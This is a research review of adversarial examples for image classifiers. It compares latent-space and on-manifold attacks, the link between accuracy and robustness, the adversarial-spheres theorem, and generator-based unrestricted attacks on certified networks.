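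One possible explanation is small, irregular pockets of error. If the boundary is at 0 but the classifier also labels the codes between −0.8 and −0.7 as 6s, the nearest change from −1 is only 0.2, and the mean falls to 0.6. Training that removes the pocket makes the classifier slightly more accurate and brings the mean back to 1. Pockets could matter much more in a 64-dimensional latent space, because they can lie in many directions and the search returns only the closest one. Larger networks and more training data may well produce fewer pockets, which would fit the results from the 80 classifiers, though that experiment didn't test for pockets directly.

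Another possible explanation is that less accurate classifiers misclassify more of the starting images. A misclassified image probably needs only a small latent change to flip the prediction to the correct class. But this effect is too small to explain the whole difference. Based on their test accuracies, the random forest should misclassify about eight more of the 100 digits than LeNet. Even if $\Delta z$ were zero for all eight, the mean would fall by only about 0.13, and the actual gap is 0.37.

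If pockets are the explanation, the mean latent change should level off as classifiers approach perfect accuracy, because once no pockets remain, the nearest change of label is at the true boundary.

### A second test with separate generators

In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) tested the relation again with a design that comes closer to counting errors. Like Stutz and colleagues, they trained a separate generator $G_y$ for each class. Their search ends when the classifier gives the image any label other than $y$. If each generator produces only images of its own class, every image the search finds is one the classifier gets wrong, and the search would find nothing at any distance against a perfect classifier.

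The search first pulls the starting code $z_0$ towards the centre of the latent space, where images are more typical, and then uses gradients to look for the smallest change $\delta$ that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta}\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{n}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\big(G_y(z_1+\delta)\big)\neq y,\qquad z_1=\frac{z_0}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the code, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the code shrinks by 10.6%. One of their metrics is the smallest change, averaged over 600 images. Another is the share of images for which the search finds no error within a fixed distance. They compute both from the codes of real images and from random codes.

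They used handwritten digits, CelebA faces labelled female or male, and photographs of bedrooms and churches. For each dataset they trained 15 small convolutional networks, three for each of five training methods. The table gives mean test accuracy followed by mean latent distance, for real images with $\epsilon=0.5$.

| Training | Digits | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch only | 98.0%, 0.302 | 94.3%, 0.070 | 93.9%, 0.065 |
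| Several epochs | 99.1%, 0.339 | 97.6%, 0.095 | 98.4%, 0.098 |
| With shifted, recoloured or partly erased images | 98.8%, 0.347 | 96.3%, 0.090 | 97.4%, 0.099 |
| With visible random noise | 98.9%, 0.336 | 96.2%, 0.088 | 92.8%, 0.103 |
| With both kinds of alteration | 98.3%, 0.342 | 94.8%, 0.082 | 93.6%, 0.094 |

Buzhinsky and colleagues conclude that latent robustness is associated with accuracy. The face results support this strongly, since sorting the five groups by accuracy or by latent distance gives the same order. The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker. For digits, the networks trained for one epoch have the shortest distance, but the other four groups, with accuracies from 98.3% to 99.1%, show no clear order. For scenes, the least accurate group has the largest distance. Noise in the accuracy figures may explain part of this, because the scene validation set has only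 600 images, so one percentage point is six images. The second metric agrees better with accuracy on scenes, where the search failed on 44.4% and 41.5% of images for the two most accurate groups and on 31.7% to 37.6% for the others.

Differences in accuracy or in resistance to pixel attacks could have driven these results, because the training methods changed both. On faces, the average pixel change needed to fool a network was about four times as large after noise training as after ordinary training, but the latent distance was slightly smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, with five networks per dataset, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) reported no association or a negative one between pixel and latent robustness on faces and scenes. With 15 networks, they call the evidence inconclusive. They also found that, at similar latent distances, the images that fooled noise-trained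 networks differed more from the originals, both in their pixels and to the eye. Equal latent distances can therefore correspond to quite different visible changes, even with the same generator.

They also ran a smaller test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with five existing classifiers and a generator called BigGAN. The correlations between accuracy and the latent metrics ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. With only five classifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so these results are weak support. The classifier with the largest latent distance was trained for robustness and had 52.2% accuracy, while a standard network with 72.2% accuracy had a smaller latent distance. The latent metrics correlated much more strongly, at 0.79 to 0.97, with accuracy on BigGAN's own images. Latent distance may therefore partly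 measure how accurate a classifier is on a particular generator's images rather than on real photographs.

Why should accuracy and latent distance be related at all? Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that both measure natural errors, accuracy among random images and latent distance among the worst ones nearby. They also mention a possible link to earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues, who connected resistance to worst-case changes with resistance to random noise. A simple case shows how such a link could work. Suppose codes follow a standard normal distribution and the codes that a classifier gets wrong fill everything beyond a straight boundary. If its error rate is $\mu$, the boundary lies at a distance of

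$$d=-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

from the centre, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 10% gives a distance of 1.28, 1% gives 2.33, and 0.1% gives 3.09. Latent distance then rises with accuracy, but slowly. Errors in real networks needn't form such a tidy region, and Buzhinsky and colleagues call both of their explanations speculative.

They also acknowledge that they can't conclude the classifiers were wrong about the generated images, and that the gender of a person who doesn't exist isn't well defined. With $\epsilon=0.5$, about half of the smallest changes to faces left visible artefacts. On digits, the search often went far enough to reach codes the generators had never been trained on. They suggest having people label the results. Stutz and colleagues used a different approach and reached a similar conclusion about accuracy, finding that robustness to on-manifold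 examples was "clearly related to generalization".

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Later work provides little evidence on this question. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) measured how accuracy changes with distance from a well-classified centre in the latent space of a StyleGAN2 generator trained on corrupted images. Accuracy fell with distance, and it fell faster for a classifier trained on clean images than for one trained on corrupted images. This fits the idea that better-trained classifiers start to fail further from the centre. But only one of the two classifiers had been trained on the corruptions used in the test, so the result reflects the match between training and test data as much as general accuracy.

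The more recent evolutionary study by Nesmachnow and Toutouh doesn't test the correlation between accuracy and latent distance, because it attacked only one classifier per dataset and reported no latent distances. Its digit classifier was over 99% accurate and its CIFAR-10 classifier 94.4%. The search fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier about twice as often, but the two attacks also differed in task and generator, and the CIFAR-10 search used a larger population.

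Its results do vary widely between digits, which an average would not show. With the more productive of the two fitness functions, the classifier mislabelled only 1,698 of the images requested as 9s, but about 64 times as many of those requested as 3s. Part of that difference could come from the generator, which may produce strange 3s more readily than strange 9s. A comparison of mean latent distances should therefore use the same mix of classes for every classifier, as Zhao and colleagues did with ten images of each digit.

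### Comparing distances across generators

Raw latent distances from different generators aren't comparable. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the TreeLSTM and the random forest have similar accuracies, 89% and 90%, but their mean distances are 0.26 and 1.24. This doesn't make the random forest five times as robust, because the TreeLSTM's distance is measured in a latent space of sentences and the random forest's in a latent space of digits.

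Distances differ between latent spaces partly because the codes differ in length. A random code of 64 normally distributed numbers lies about 8 units from the centre, and one of 511 numbers lies about 22.6 units away. Buzhinsky and colleagues correct for this by dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the code length. The same correction gives 0.155 for the random forest and 0.20 for LeNet in Zhao and colleagues' digit results. Both teams used the same type of GAN with 64-number codes on the same dataset, so the corrected values should be about as comparable as possible. Yet Buzhinsky and colleagues' least accurate digit networks, at 98.0% accuracy, have a distance of 0.302, well above the 0.20 for LeNet, which is 98.71% accurate. Separate generators for each class, the pull towards the centre and the different search method could all contribute to this gap, which is larger than the one between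 LeNet and the random forest.

No rescaling can fully solve the problem, because a generator's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Two generators could produce the same images with the same probabilities, even if a long stretch of latent space controls a digit's slant in one and the gap in a 5 in the other. The latent distance measured for a classifier sensitive to slant would then depend on which generator was used.

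Comparisons within one generator avoid most of this if the starting images and the search are also the same. Repeating them with a second generator would show whether the ranking of the classifiers depends on the generator. For a measure that is easier to compare across generators, one could divide the distance at which the prediction changes by the distance along the same path at which people start to see another class. In the one-dimensional example, this ratio is 0.5 for the clear error, 0.95 for the borderline case and 1.3 for the correct prediction. But it requires human labels, which Zhao and colleagues' proposal was meant to avoid.

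## Does an accurate classifier still make clear mistakes on the data manifold?

The distance at which an image's true class changes is hard to measure on photographs but easier on the computer-labelled curves of Kindermans and Staats. They attacked a very accurate classifier of these curves and found few errors on the manifold. In an experiment on points in a 500-dimensional space, however, almost every point had an error close to it, which seems to contradict their result.

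### Curves with a computable answer

The latent code determines 100 points on each curve. To find the true class, a program joins the points with straight lines and checks whether any cross. It then shades the pixels near the points to make a 60-by-60-pixel image. In the main version, SineNet, the latent code has 1,200 numbers, which set the sizes, frequencies and phases of 300 waves that add up to the curve. About 35% of the curves cross themselves.

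Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, without repeating any of their 66 million curves. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 test curves correctly. With less data, the same training procedure did worse, reaching 97.95% with about two million curves and only 89.35% with about 33,000.

To see how hard each curve is, they measured how far its code must move before the true class changes. They moved the code in directions given by the gradients of a network trained on a different family of curves, so that the directions would be less likely to share the errors of the network under test. They tried nine distances between 0.01875 and 4.8 and recomputed the true class after each move. The smallest move that changed the class is an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary.

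Of the curves that the network got wrong, 53% lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with about 6% of all test curves. Moving a curve that far barely changes the drawing, so over half of the network's errors were on curves that look almost the same as a curve of the other class. Many of these have a crossing that people would also struggle to spot.

The latent-space attack used projected gradient descent on the network's own predictions, with the same nine limits on the size of the change. The most damaging limit, 0.075, still left 94.8% accuracy, though the error rate rose about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%. Taking the worst of the nine results for each curve separately would give a lower accuracy. A pixel attack on the same network cut accuracy to 12.86% with a total change of 0.15, which is very hard to see.

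The pixel attack worked about as well on easy curves as on hard ones, so its errors were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general. The latent attack's errors were closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary test errors, and they tend to look ambiguous. A few errors were still relatively far from the boundary, and Kindermans and Staats accept that these could be truly adversarial.

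### Why a longer latent search did not find more errors

The latent attack on the curves became less effective when the limit rose above 0.075, whereas a larger limit normally makes a pixel attack more effective. Suppose a curve has a narrow gap between two strokes and the network correctly answers "no crossing". The attack moves the code to make "crossing" more likely, and with an accurate network the obvious way to do that is to close the gap. A small move might leave a gap so narrow that the network misses it and wrongly answers "crossing". A larger move pushes one stroke through the other, so "crossing" becomes the correct answer. If the attack continues, the crossing grows into a large loop, and the curve is easier to classify than it was at the start.

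The larger attacks changed more true classes and often moved the curve past the region where the network makes errors. The same thing happened in the one-dimensional example, but here the program detected the class changes by recomputing the true class.

### Training with pixel noise

If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, training on images from around the manifold should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Over 3,600 pixels, that noise has a typical total size of 4.8, 32 times the size of the pixel attack. Accuracy under the attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were again concentrated near the true boundary.

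They estimate that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful pixel attacks, because training with noise removed about that share. This seems a little too simple, since training with noise may also make a network smoother in ways unrelated to the manifold. But they also have some more direct evidence. When they split the attacks on the noise-trained network into a part along the original manifold and a part leading off it, the second part accounted for most of the attacks' power.

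Kindermans and Staats also warn that the defence gets harder as the number of pixels grows. At 120 by 120 pixels, test accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack only reduced it to 98.62%. But the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. With noise training, accuracy was 96.50% under an attack of size 0.15. An image with four times as many pixels needs an attack of size 0.30 for the same change per pixel, and accuracy under that attack was 88.52%. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so filling it with training examples takes more and more data. They don't expect noise training to scale indefinitely.

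### Are on-manifold errors just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues found a link between accuracy and on-manifold robustness, which led them to call on-manifold adversarial examples "merely generalization errors". Part of this claim is true almost by definition, because any image that the process behind the data can produce and the classifier gets wrong could have turned up in the test set. The other part, that a classifier with fewer test errors is also harder to attack, needs evidence.

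Their FONTS data consist of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, rescaled and rotated. The attack can adjust these transformations while keeping the letter fixed, so the true class is known. They trained five small convolutional networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked 2,500 test images. As the training set grew, the test error and the attack's success rate fell together.

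The relation between better generalization and better on-manifold robustness was also clear on EMNIST, where the manifold had to be learned with generative models. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, which the paper attributes to generated images that weren't close enough to real errors. The relation still held on CelebA, despite the poor quality of the generated faces.

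The success rate of pixel attacks, by contrast, barely changed as the test error fell, unless the networks had been adversarially trained. Stutz and colleagues also found the closest point on the known FONTS manifold to each attacked image. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A well-trained classifier has a low, nearly flat loss along the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in a direction that points away from the manifold.

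If on-manifold errors are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit shrank where the manifold was harder to learn, and it mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the generative model with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the benefit, which suggests that the generative model had caused the decline.

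These results support the claim for the classifiers tested. But a low test error doesn't guarantee that on-manifold errors are hard to find, because errors can be too rare to appear in any realistic test set even when almost every input has one nearby.

### An error near every point on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first presented as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in $n=500$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A point's class is the sphere it lies on. Their attack follows the classifier's gradient but rescales the point to its original radius after every step, so the point stays on the manifold and keeps its true class.

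A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an adversarial attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest to each other were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that something like this has to happen. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $\mu$ the share of the sphere that it covers, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For any classifier with $\mu$ between 0 and one half, the theorem gives

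$$d(E) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The $O$ allows for a constant factor, but simulations show that the expression inside it is already a close approximation to the largest possible average distance.

A 1977 result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman shows that a classifier keeps a fixed amount of error as far as possible from everything else by putting it all into one round cap at a pole. Scattering the errors would bring them closer to more points. The remaining step in the proof is to calculate how far the cap extends, which depends on the dimension.

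On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches about 11 degrees from the pole, and most points are far away from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. The squared coordinates of a point must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}=0.045$ in size, and its distribution is close to normal. A cap with 1% of the surface therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of

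$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.104$$

That is only 6 degrees from the equator, although the cap is centred on the pole. Most random points are near the equator too, so their average distance to the cap is also about 0.10, whereas two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 50,000 dimensions |
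|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.023 |

Greater accuracy moves errors farther away, but slowly. Doubling the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 requires an error rate about 6,000 times lower. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs with different amounts of data. Whenever they could measure both the error rate and the distance, the distance was close to the largest the theorem allows for that error rate. A particular network design is therefore unlikely to explain why errors are so close on this dataset. The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no errors.

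A simpler network in the same study shows how a classifier can be nearly perfect on random points and still be easy to attack. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it places a point $x$ on the inner sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i x_i^2 < 1$$

and is perfect if every learned coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length fairly evenly over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. If that average is around 0.8, coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out and the answer is right. An attacker can shift the point's length into the coordinates with coefficients above 1 until the sum exceeds 1. A random point would almost never look like that. With 50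 million training points, the network learned coefficients that were all in range, and it had no adversarial examples.

### Nearness to an error and nearness to the boundary

The studies of curves and spheres seem to disagree because they measure different distances. Gilmer and colleagues measure how far a point is from the nearest error, while Kindermans and Staats mainly ask how far an error is from the true boundary. A classifier could have an error near every input even if all its errors were close to the true boundary.

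Every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one, so all errors there are equally clear mistakes. Kindermans and Staats object that these points aren't images or sounds, and that "imperceptible change" doesn't apply to them. They also point out that Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues assume the classes lie on separate manifolds. Real classes can meet, as when a handwritten 7 is indistinguishable from a 1. If the manifolds are separate, the search can't cross the true boundary, and nobody can measure how close an error is to it.

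The geometry of the spheres also has consequences for the curves. If codes follow a standard normal distribution and a share $\mu$ of them are errors, a similar theorem guarantees that the share of codes with an error within a distance $r$ is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r\big)$$

Of the 1,200 numbers in a SineNet code, 900 are standard normal and the other 300, the phases, are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Converting normal numbers to uniform phases stretches distances by a factor of at most 2.51, so the guarantee still holds if $r$ is divided by 2.51. With an error rate of 1.25%, at least 37% of the curves must have an error within 4.8, the largest distance that Kindermans and Staats tried. But their attack produced errors on at most 5.2% of curves at any distance, so at 4.8 it must have missed an available error for roughly a third of the curves.

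The 94.8% accuracy therefore shows that this particular attack rarely ends on an error, but not that errors are rare nearby. Their explanation for the weakness of larger attacks is consistent with this, since an attack that goes straight through the true boundary can pass over the errors beside it. The same calculation shows that over 90% of the curves have a curve of the other class within a distance of 4.8, while two random codes are about 61 apart. In a space with so many dimensions, nearly every point is fairly close to the true boundary, and so to the errors that collect there. Kindermans and Staats reconcile the findings similarly by combining their results with a theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which implies that some correctly classified inputs must lie close to test errors.

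In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks to separate two classes of points drawn uniformly from regions that don't overlap. Test accuracy was above 99%, but an evolutionary search still found a misclassified point inside the training distribution near almost every correctly classified one. The misclassified points formed a continuous band beside the class boundary, with no sign of isolated pockets elsewhere.

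Enough data made some of these networks robust, but the amount required grew quickly with dimension. Networks in 100 dimensions needed almost 100 times as many training points as those in 20, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. Robustness also depended on chance. For one robust network in 20 dimensions, retraining on newly drawn data gave an attack success rate of 8%, but retraining from new starting weights gave 99%. Test accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which networks were robust.

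Madan and colleagues' search also found errors in low dimensions, where gradient attacks fail. On the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues' gradient attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, but they noted that errors might still exist. Madan and colleagues' result makes that more likely.

### Do these results carry over to real images?

The sphere theorem depends on data being spread evenly in every direction, which real images aren't. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where most of the variation lies along about 100 of the 784 possible directions. They constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from them, measured across all pixels. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3, so its errors are much closer than its accuracy requires. An adversarially trained network had an average distance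 of about 5.0 with twice the error rate, which shows that errors on MNIST can be moved farther away without making them rarer.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a region whose volume is at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the changes to be resisted and $C$ is a constant that depends on the classifier. If every class has such a region and the regions are well separated, a robust classifier exists. It can assign each region, plus a margin of $\epsilon$ around it, to that region's class.

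A classifier can be robust even when the data lie on a sphere. Pal and colleagues put one class within 0.1 of a chosen point, with as many examples near the centre of that patch as near its rim, and spread the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut through the sphere then classifies the points robustly. The theorem about spheres still holds, but it isn't useful for data packed so tightly.

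In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested whether real images are packed in this way. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* uses photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures grouped according to which program made them. They fitted a box around the images of each class and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With boxes that small, a well-known theorem about the inevitability of adversarial examples gives a negative lower bound on their probability, so it guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough estimates, because most of the images in each box were altered copies of a few hundred originals.

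Despite this, pixel attacks became easier as resolution increased, across 192 networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A test by Kindermans and Staats suggests that the cause may be the added directions that lead off the manifold. Redrawing the same curves with more pixels adds many such directions and none that lie along the manifold, and it made the pixel attack stronger and the latent attack weaker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

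Experiments on more realistic images either use weaker classifiers or leave the true class uncertain. Madan and colleagues rendered half a million pictures of 3D objects, so they knew what each picture showed. Their search found an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. But the networks they trained on these pictures were only 58% to 82% accurate on familiar objects, so we can infer little from this result about accurate classifiers.

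*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* attacked stronger classifiers through learned generators. Accuracy fell from 98.82% to 10.74% on MNIST, from 91.80% to 3.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.72% to 0.26% on ImageNet, which is very different from the 94.8% on curves. However, the paper relies on class-conditional generators to preserve the true class, and acknowledges that the resulting images can be far from the originals. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the drop came from images that changed class, from generated images that no real process would produce, or from classifiers that really are much worse on the manifold than the curve classifier. The curve classifier had a simpler task and about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet contains.

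Whether on-manifold or off-manifold changes fool a classifier more easily depends on how researchers approximate the manifold. When the same paper limited CIFAR-10 attacks to the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions in which they vary least. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximated the manifold separately around each image and found that off-manifold errors were significantly closer to the original than on-manifold ones. Its on-manifold changes were also visually meaningful and showed features of the target class. In one example, the attack changes a plane into a bird, but no labelling program exists for photographs to determine whether the true class changed too.

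## Do latent-space examples fool classifiers trained to resist attack?

Many latent-space examples fool classifiers trained to resist attack, although the best-known figures overstate the attack's strength. Song and colleagues attacked five classifiers that had some defence against small pixel changes, then had people label the resulting images. Most clearly belonged to the requested class, so the classifiers had misclassified them.

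Two of the five networks, both digit classifiers, have certified error limits. Changing each pixel by up to 0.1 is guaranteed not to cause errors on more than 35.0% of images for Raghunathan and colleagues' network, or 5.8% for Wong and Kolter's. The other three networks were adversarially trained. One classifies digits, one classifies house numbers, and one classifies CelebA faces as female or male.

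To attack the certified networks, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit and counted any wrong prediction as a success. For the other networks, they also chose the wrong answer in advance and generated 100 images for each pair of requested class and wrong answer.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of pixel attacks | Misclassified generated images that people accepted |
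|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 95.8% | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits, certified (Wong and Kolter) | 98.2% | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarially trained | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, adversarially trained | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Adding a small pixel pattern to the generated images made no consistent difference. For the three adversarially trained networks, the last column became 85.0%, 91.6% and 86.7%.

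### What the percentages count

The last two columns are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The pixel-attack figures are shares of all the images attacked, while the last column is a share of images that the classifier had already got wrong, since the search restarts until it succeeds.

The search could have the same "success rate" against two classifiers even if one misclassifies half of a generator's images and the other misclassifies one in a million. With enough restarts, it could return 1,000 misclassified images for each classifier, and people might accept 888 from each set. We could distinguish the classifiers by the number of restarts, but Song and colleagues don't report it.

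Out of 10,000 generated images, people read nearly 8,900 as the requested digit while Wong and Kolter's network classified them as a different digit. The human labels seem fairly reliable, since the same procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. However, all five people agreed on only about half of the generated images, so some of the accepted ones may be hard to read.

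### Ones, easy datasets and other networks

The weakest result is for the digit 1. People accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the misclassified 1s, compared with averages of 90.8% and 92.3% for the other nine digits, so for about half of the 1s the classifier's answer can't count as a clear mistake. A 1 is a single stroke, so perhaps there are few ways to change its shape without turning it into a 7 or a shape that isn't clearly any digit. If so, the search had little room to find real errors.

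Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because people find them easier to label than the small photographs in CIFAR-10 or the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. That makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves open whether the attack would produce valid images where classes are harder to tell apart.

They also took the images made against the adversarially trained digit network, discarded those that people had rejected, and tested other networks on the rest. The table gives error rates, calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

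| Network | Errors on ordinary digits | Errors on the accepted images | Errors when the attack also adds a pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the attacked network, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter) | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

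Without the pixel pattern, the other networks made five to ten times as many errors as usual, so the images are harder to classify than ordinary digits. But the two undefended networks still classified 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly, so most of the errors are specific to the attacked network. This limits the attack when the attacker can't access the real classifier, but it supports the human labels, because ordinary networks mostly classify the images the same way people do.

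### How far does the search beat random sampling?

The adversarially trained digit network has 98.4% accuracy, so it misclassifies about one ordinary digit in 62. Someone could therefore collect misclassified digits without any search, by generating images from random codes and keeping those the network gets wrong. Song and colleagues didn't compare their search with this procedure, so they haven't shown that the search adds anything.

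A rough estimate suggests that, on compute alone, random sampling may well be a better attack than the search on the two certified networks. Based on their accuracies, Raghunathan and colleagues' network misclassifies about one digit in 24, and Wong and Kolter's about one in 56. The search runs 100 gradient steps per attempt, and each step takes more compute than generating and classifying one random image. An attacker could therefore generate and classify 100 random images with less compute than one attempt uses. If these images are about as difficult as real digits, the first network should misclassify about four of them and the second about two, while an attempt returns at most one image.

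The search has a clearer advantage over random sampling when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. If the adversarially trained network's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, an attacker would need about 560 random images for each error of the desired kind, which is comparable to the 500 steps in one search attempt. But errors aren't spread evenly, and some, such as classifying a 0 as a 1, may be extremely rare. Song and colleagues obtained 100 images for every pair of digits, which random sampling probably couldn't match with a reasonable number of images. The search's advantage should also grow as classifiers become more accurate. If a classifier misclassifies one image in a million, random sampling is close to useless, while a search may still find an error near almost every starting point, as it did on the spheres.

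Random sampling would also collect the generator's mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the share of each method's examples that people accept. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) provides a comparison close to this.

### Retraining the generator

Dunn and colleagues don't search for codes. They retrain the generator until random codes often produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Alongside its usual loss, the generator receives a penalty equal to the lead of the requested class $y$ over its best rival in the classifier's scores:

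$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}} = f(\hat x)_y - \max_{c\neq y} f(\hat x)_c$$

When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch with one loss for realism and another for fooling the classifier, the gradients of the two losses came to point in nearly opposite directions, so the easiest way to make an image more adversarial was to make it less realistic. The conflict was much weaker when they started from a generator already trained to produce digits. Even then, the share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100% while the images became noticeably unrealistic, and they acknowledge that the correct label may change when this happens. To solve this, they included the fooling loss in only about one training step in ten.

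They tested the method on the same certified network by Wong and Kolter and hired people to label the misclassified images.

| Generator | Classifier | Misclassified images that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained to fool the classifier | Certified | 80% |
| Retrained to fool the classifier | Ordinary small network | 90% |
| Not retrained | Certified | 66% |

The last row nearly provides the missing baseline. When an ordinary generator and the certified network gave a random image different labels, people chose the generator's label 66% of the time. Even without an attack, classifier errors therefore outnumbered generator failures by about two to one. Retraining raised the share to 80% and made misclassified images far more common, though Dunn and colleagues don't give the exact error rate for random images. That increase means the attack must be finding more than the generator's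 own failures.

Song and colleagues' 88.8% on the same network is also well above 66%, but they used a different generator from Dunn and colleagues. They also took a majority vote of five people, while Dunn and colleagues don't describe using one. Individual judgements contain more mistakes than majority votes, so part of the gap between 88.8% and 80% may come from how the judgements were collected rather than from the attacks.

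In the first two rows, people accepted 90% of the images that fooled the ordinary network but only 80% of those that fooled the certified one. We would expect this gap if stronger classifiers leave fewer valid examples because they force the generator to distort its images more. However, the comparison covers only one network of each kind, and the two also differ in design.

Dunn and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet by retraining BigGAN. Within 40 steps of this retraining, a standard classifier got over 99% of BigGAN's images wrong. When they targeted a chosen wrong label, an automatic score of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12. They don't describe any human labelling of these images, so we can't tell how many of the classifier's errors are real.

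### Were the defences meant to stop this?

A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper called the results against certified and adversarially trained networks "somewhat misleading", because the networks' designers had only promised resistance to small perturbations. In the published version, Song and colleagues concede that their attack doesn't break the certified defence, because the two assume different kinds of attacker. Rohin Shah makes the same point in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and finds the result unsurprising for that reason.

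Song and colleagues consider any input that fools a classifier without confusing people a potential security threat. An attacker who makes an input from scratch has no reason to stay within 0.1 per pixel of an existing one. The certificates still hold, but they cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats unrestricted examples from generative models as a separate category from small perturbations.

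To match the latent-space attack's success rates, Song and colleagues raised the pixel attack's limit, $\epsilon$, to 0.31 for Raghunathan and colleagues' network and to 0.2 for Wong and Kolter's, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. When people were shown an attacked image next to a real one, they picked out the pixel-attacked image 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the latent-space image 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so both kinds of image were usually recognisable as fakes. A reviewer thought the latent-space digits looked distorted too, and that the pixel-attacked ones still looked like digits on a fuzzy background. The matching is also doubtful, because it compares the share of pixel-attacked images that fooled the classifier with the share of fooling latent-space images that people accepted.

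### Does training on latent-space examples help?

The reviewers also suggested training on the generated images themselves, which Shah wanted to see too. Dunn and colleagues found that 300 training steps, with 64 generated images per step, were enough for an effective defence against Song and colleagues' attack. Because the generator stays fixed, a classifier can learn to handle the images that the search can reach.

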